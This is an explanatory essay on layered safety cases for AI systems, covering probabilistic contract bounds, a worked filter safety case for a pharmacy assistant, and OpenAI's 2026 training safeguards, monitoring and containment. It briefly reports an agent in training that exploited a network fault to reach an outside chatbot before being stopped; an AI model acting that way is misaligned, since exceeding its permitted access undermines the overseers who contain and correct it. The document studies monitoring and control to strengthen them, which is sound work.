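Engineers can also argue for a layered system by giving each layer a contract. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper that Saddek Bensalem and colleagues published in May 2026, applies this idea to AI agents. As in ContrAgent, each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Here, however, each layer meets its guarantee only with a stated probability, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

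Their running example is a care-home robot. A carer tells it to visit three rooms, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, and avoid disturbing anyone resting. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the instruction and the home's policies before the robot has looked at its surroundings. The operational layer then checks the surroundings and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

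Bensalem and colleagues argue that each check needs information that does not exist at the previous stage, so no single guardrail can do all three. A filter that checks the carer's instruction cannot detect that Room 15 will be closed an hour later. They cite a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote and 30.4% for the safety of what they did. They describe these scores as consistent with their argument, not proof of it.

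Their stronger claim, that three layers are the minimum, is partly a matter of definition. In an appendix they explain that any adequate design must contain the three stages "either explicitly or implicitly", so a single program that made all three checks at the right times would count as three layers. The point about information still holds. If the pharmacy's assistant could order repeat prescriptions, the filter could check the request, but another check would have to read the prescription record when the order went through. For a question about poisoning, however, no new information arrives later, so every layer reads the same text and contracts add little.

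### The chain-rule bound

The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability gives

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given O and U)

where U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. With invented values of 98%, 99% and 99.5%, the result is about 96.5%. The formula is exact and does not assume independence, because each term already takes account of the ones before it.

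A team that knows only the separate rates can use a weaker bound, P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. If those rates are 98%, 99% and 99.5%, P(safe) is at least 96.5% and at most 98%, the lowest of the three. Dependence between reliable layers therefore has little effect on the robot's overall probability of being safe.

A further bound in the paper, which adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, is wrong as printed. Suppose a single cause makes all three layers fail together 10% of the time, and they never fail otherwise. The system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3, or 100%. Adding only the two largest of the three pairwise chances gives a valid bound, which here is 90%. The error matters for a safety case because the printed formula overstates safety when all the layers share a cause of failure.

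The framework's conclusion about correlation has to be reversed for a filter. Bensalem and colleagues point out that if the layers share a language model, an estimate that assumes independence will be too pessimistic. This is correct for the robot, because any single failure makes the system unsafe, and failures that coincide make it unsafe less often than failures that are spread out. The pharmacy gives a harmful answer only if the model and the filter both fail, so the same estimate would be too optimistic. If two layers have failure rates of 10% and 1%, going from independent failures to failures that coincide as much as possible lowers the failure rate from 10.9% to 10% for a system that needs both layers, but raises it from 0.1% to 1% for a system that needs only one.

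### Whether anyone can measure the conditional probabilities

To estimate the second term in the chain rule, a team needs runs in which the first guarantee held. A person has to label each run, because the first layer sometimes approves a bad plan. To support a figure of 99.5% for the last layer at 95% confidence, the team then needs 598 failure-free runs in which both earlier guarantees held.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the statistical difficulties. They list methods that tolerate some dependence between an agent's steps, such as martingale bounds, but none that also handles several different layers and a shared language model. Counting each complete run as one trial avoids the dependence between steps but requires running the whole agent hundreds of times. Each added layer also makes the result less certain, because the margins of error on the separate terms combine. If a vendor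 updates the language model, the team has to estimate every term again.

They leave two larger problems open. The first is how a guarantee should weaken when its assumption is slightly false. They propose contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation, but this again requires a way to measure distance, which text lacks. The second is systems with several agents, where one agent can mislead another without sending an openly malicious instruction. They suggest a further layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. For now, they describe their bounds as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

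The pharmacy can mostly avoid conditional probabilities by testing the filter and the model on the same requests and counting how often both fail. This also gives a tighter upper limit on harmful replies than multiplying separate limits. Suppose the model answers 500 of 5,000 hazardous requests, the filter misses one of those 500, and an audit suggests that customers send about 100 hazardous requests a day. Multiplying separate upper limits for these three quantities gives at most 1.1 harmful replies a week, at 95% confidence overall. Using the joint count of one failure in 5,000 requests lowers the limit to just under one a week.

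### A fragment of the pharmacy's safety case

With those hypothetical results, the chain could make this top claim: "From 1 January to 30 June, customers who write in English and do not try to defeat the filter will get, on average, at most one harmful answer a week from the assistant." Six sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Live defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Customers send at most 122 hazardous requests a day on average | Pharmacists read 10,000 random requests a day for 100 days and found 100 hazardous ones | A poisoning in the news prompts more such questions |
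| The filter misses and the model answers at most 0.112% of hazardous requests | One joint failure in 5,000 test requests | Customers phrase their requests less plainly than the testers did |
| Every request passes through the filter | A list of all routes to the model, network rules that refuse any other route, and a daily comparison of verdicts with replies sent | Telephone staff use an internal account that nobody listed |
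| If the filter gives no verdict within two seconds, the customer gets the fixed refusal | A code review, and tests in which engineers stop, slow and overload the filter | During an outage, an engineer tells the system to let requests through |
| The filter, threshold and language model in use are the tested ones | File fingerprints and a log of settings | The model's vendor updates it without notice |
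| The chain stops a repeat within 24 hours of confirming a miss | Timed drills, and the dates of past patches | Nobody notices the miss |

The first two rows together give 122 × 0.112% × 7, or about 0.96 harmful answers a week. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95%. The next three rows are needed to apply this calculation to the live system, because the measured miss rate does not cover requests that bypass the filter.

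In this test the filter missed 50 of the 5,000 requests, its usual 1%, but the model refused 49 of them. That could happen if the vendor had trained the filter on requests that models tend to answer. If the filter and the model had both failed on 34 requests, as in the earlier table, the filter's miss rate would be the same, but the estimate would be almost five harmful answers a week and the top claim would be false.

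The case should include the main drawback of blocking on timeout, which is that customers are turned away during an outage. The assistant receives about 42,000 requests an hour, so an hour's outage would turn away about that many customers, some with urgent questions about a child. This will put pressure on whoever is on duty to let requests through. The chain could reduce the pressure by including the poisons helpline in the fixed refusal, and could require two people to approve any change to the setting.

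日本時事新聞 describes a central control system at OpenAI that likewise halts the output of the most advanced research models if the control system becomes unavailable. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a delay caused by stored permissions that remain valid for a short time. The pharmacy should check for a similar delay, because an application that stores the filter's verdicts to save time could keep using old ones after the policy changes.

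The case depends on assumptions that none of this evidence tests. It assumes that the pharmacists can recognise hazardous requests, that the 5,000 test requests resemble those customers will send over the next six months, and that nobody has published a wording that gets past both layers. Each assumption needs an owner, a review date and an observation that would show it to be false.

Within the scope of the claim, the residual risk is up to 50 harmful answers a year, with a best estimate of seven. If one in 50 of those answers leads to an injury, that is at most about one injury a year. The rest of the residual risk comes from customers who write in other languages and people who set out to defeat the filter, whom the claim does not cover. For determined attackers, the case should give the red team's result and rely on other layers. A named manager then has to accept the risk, pay for more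 protection or withdraw the feature.

Poisoning is only one branch of the safety case for the whole assistant. Separate branches would have to cover wrong doses given to innocent customers, actions taken through tools, and false alarms. More filtering can reduce the risk in one branch while increasing it in another.

### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI's safety case guidelines, published in September 2026, cover the training of its most advanced models, before any customer can use them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the three technical parts of the case: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The monitoring system is the closest equivalent to a filter, and it needs high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour. As in a filter's test report, recall measured on known kinds gives no information about unknown ones.

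Most of what is new in the guidelines concerns people. Another member of staff looks for gaps in the safety case, called defeaters here, and writes a dissent report that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically, on the same principle as blocking when a filter times out.

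凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders' performance reviews should cover the safety case and any response to an incident. The guidelines also require OpenAI to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Such tracing would help with common-cause failure, since a filter trained on a faulty model's output could inherit its faults. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

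OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers the period from training to public release. It describes four layers: the model's own alignment, containment, safeguards that block requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during research. Learned classifiers become one of the main layers when staff start using a model in their ordinary work, and they remain so after public release. Before staff use begins, OpenAI installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

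The same account gives response times for one incident. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of network blocking. The delay here came after detection, whereas the failures at Anthropic described earlier went unnoticed for weeks or months.

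As 日本時事新聞 reports it, the November account explains why several layers are better than one, but gives no miss rates for the classifiers and no estimate of how often two layers fail together. Without these figures, a reader cannot calculate the remaining risk, even if they agree that the design is sensible. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap between evidence and claim in an earlier published case.

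### What outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes its models' test results in system cards, and outside organisations test its most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European law, but it doesn't make an argument about a particular system. According to 卜, the September guidelines include commitments to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents and to give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety cases themselves.

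Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a published argument because they state a level of risk and give reasons for it. They also show how much the company relies on its filters, since the eleven-month gap in those filters led it to raise an earlier risk assessment. Outsiders can follow and dispute that reasoning, but they cannot repeat the search of private transcripts behind it. Anthropic's classifier papers are easier to check in one respect, because they report attempts and successes for each version, so a reader can calculate how uncertain the comparison between versions is.

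Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, which outsiders could review in detail, appears not to rely on filters, because it is based on what the model cannot do. As models improve, developers may have to replace such arguments with ones that rely more on classifiers and monitoring.

These documents are also hard to compare. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" can mean something quite different from another's. The pharmacy chain would need to find out which requests, attackers and version a figure from any of them referred to before using it in its own case.

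Some former OpenAI staff doubt that checks inside a company are enough. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, argues that safety staff need to be free to disagree openly and to work closely with outside experts. OpenAI had just fired all three, including Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a government inspectorate that its safety case is adequate,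 while OpenAI's guidelines give vetoes only to its own executives.
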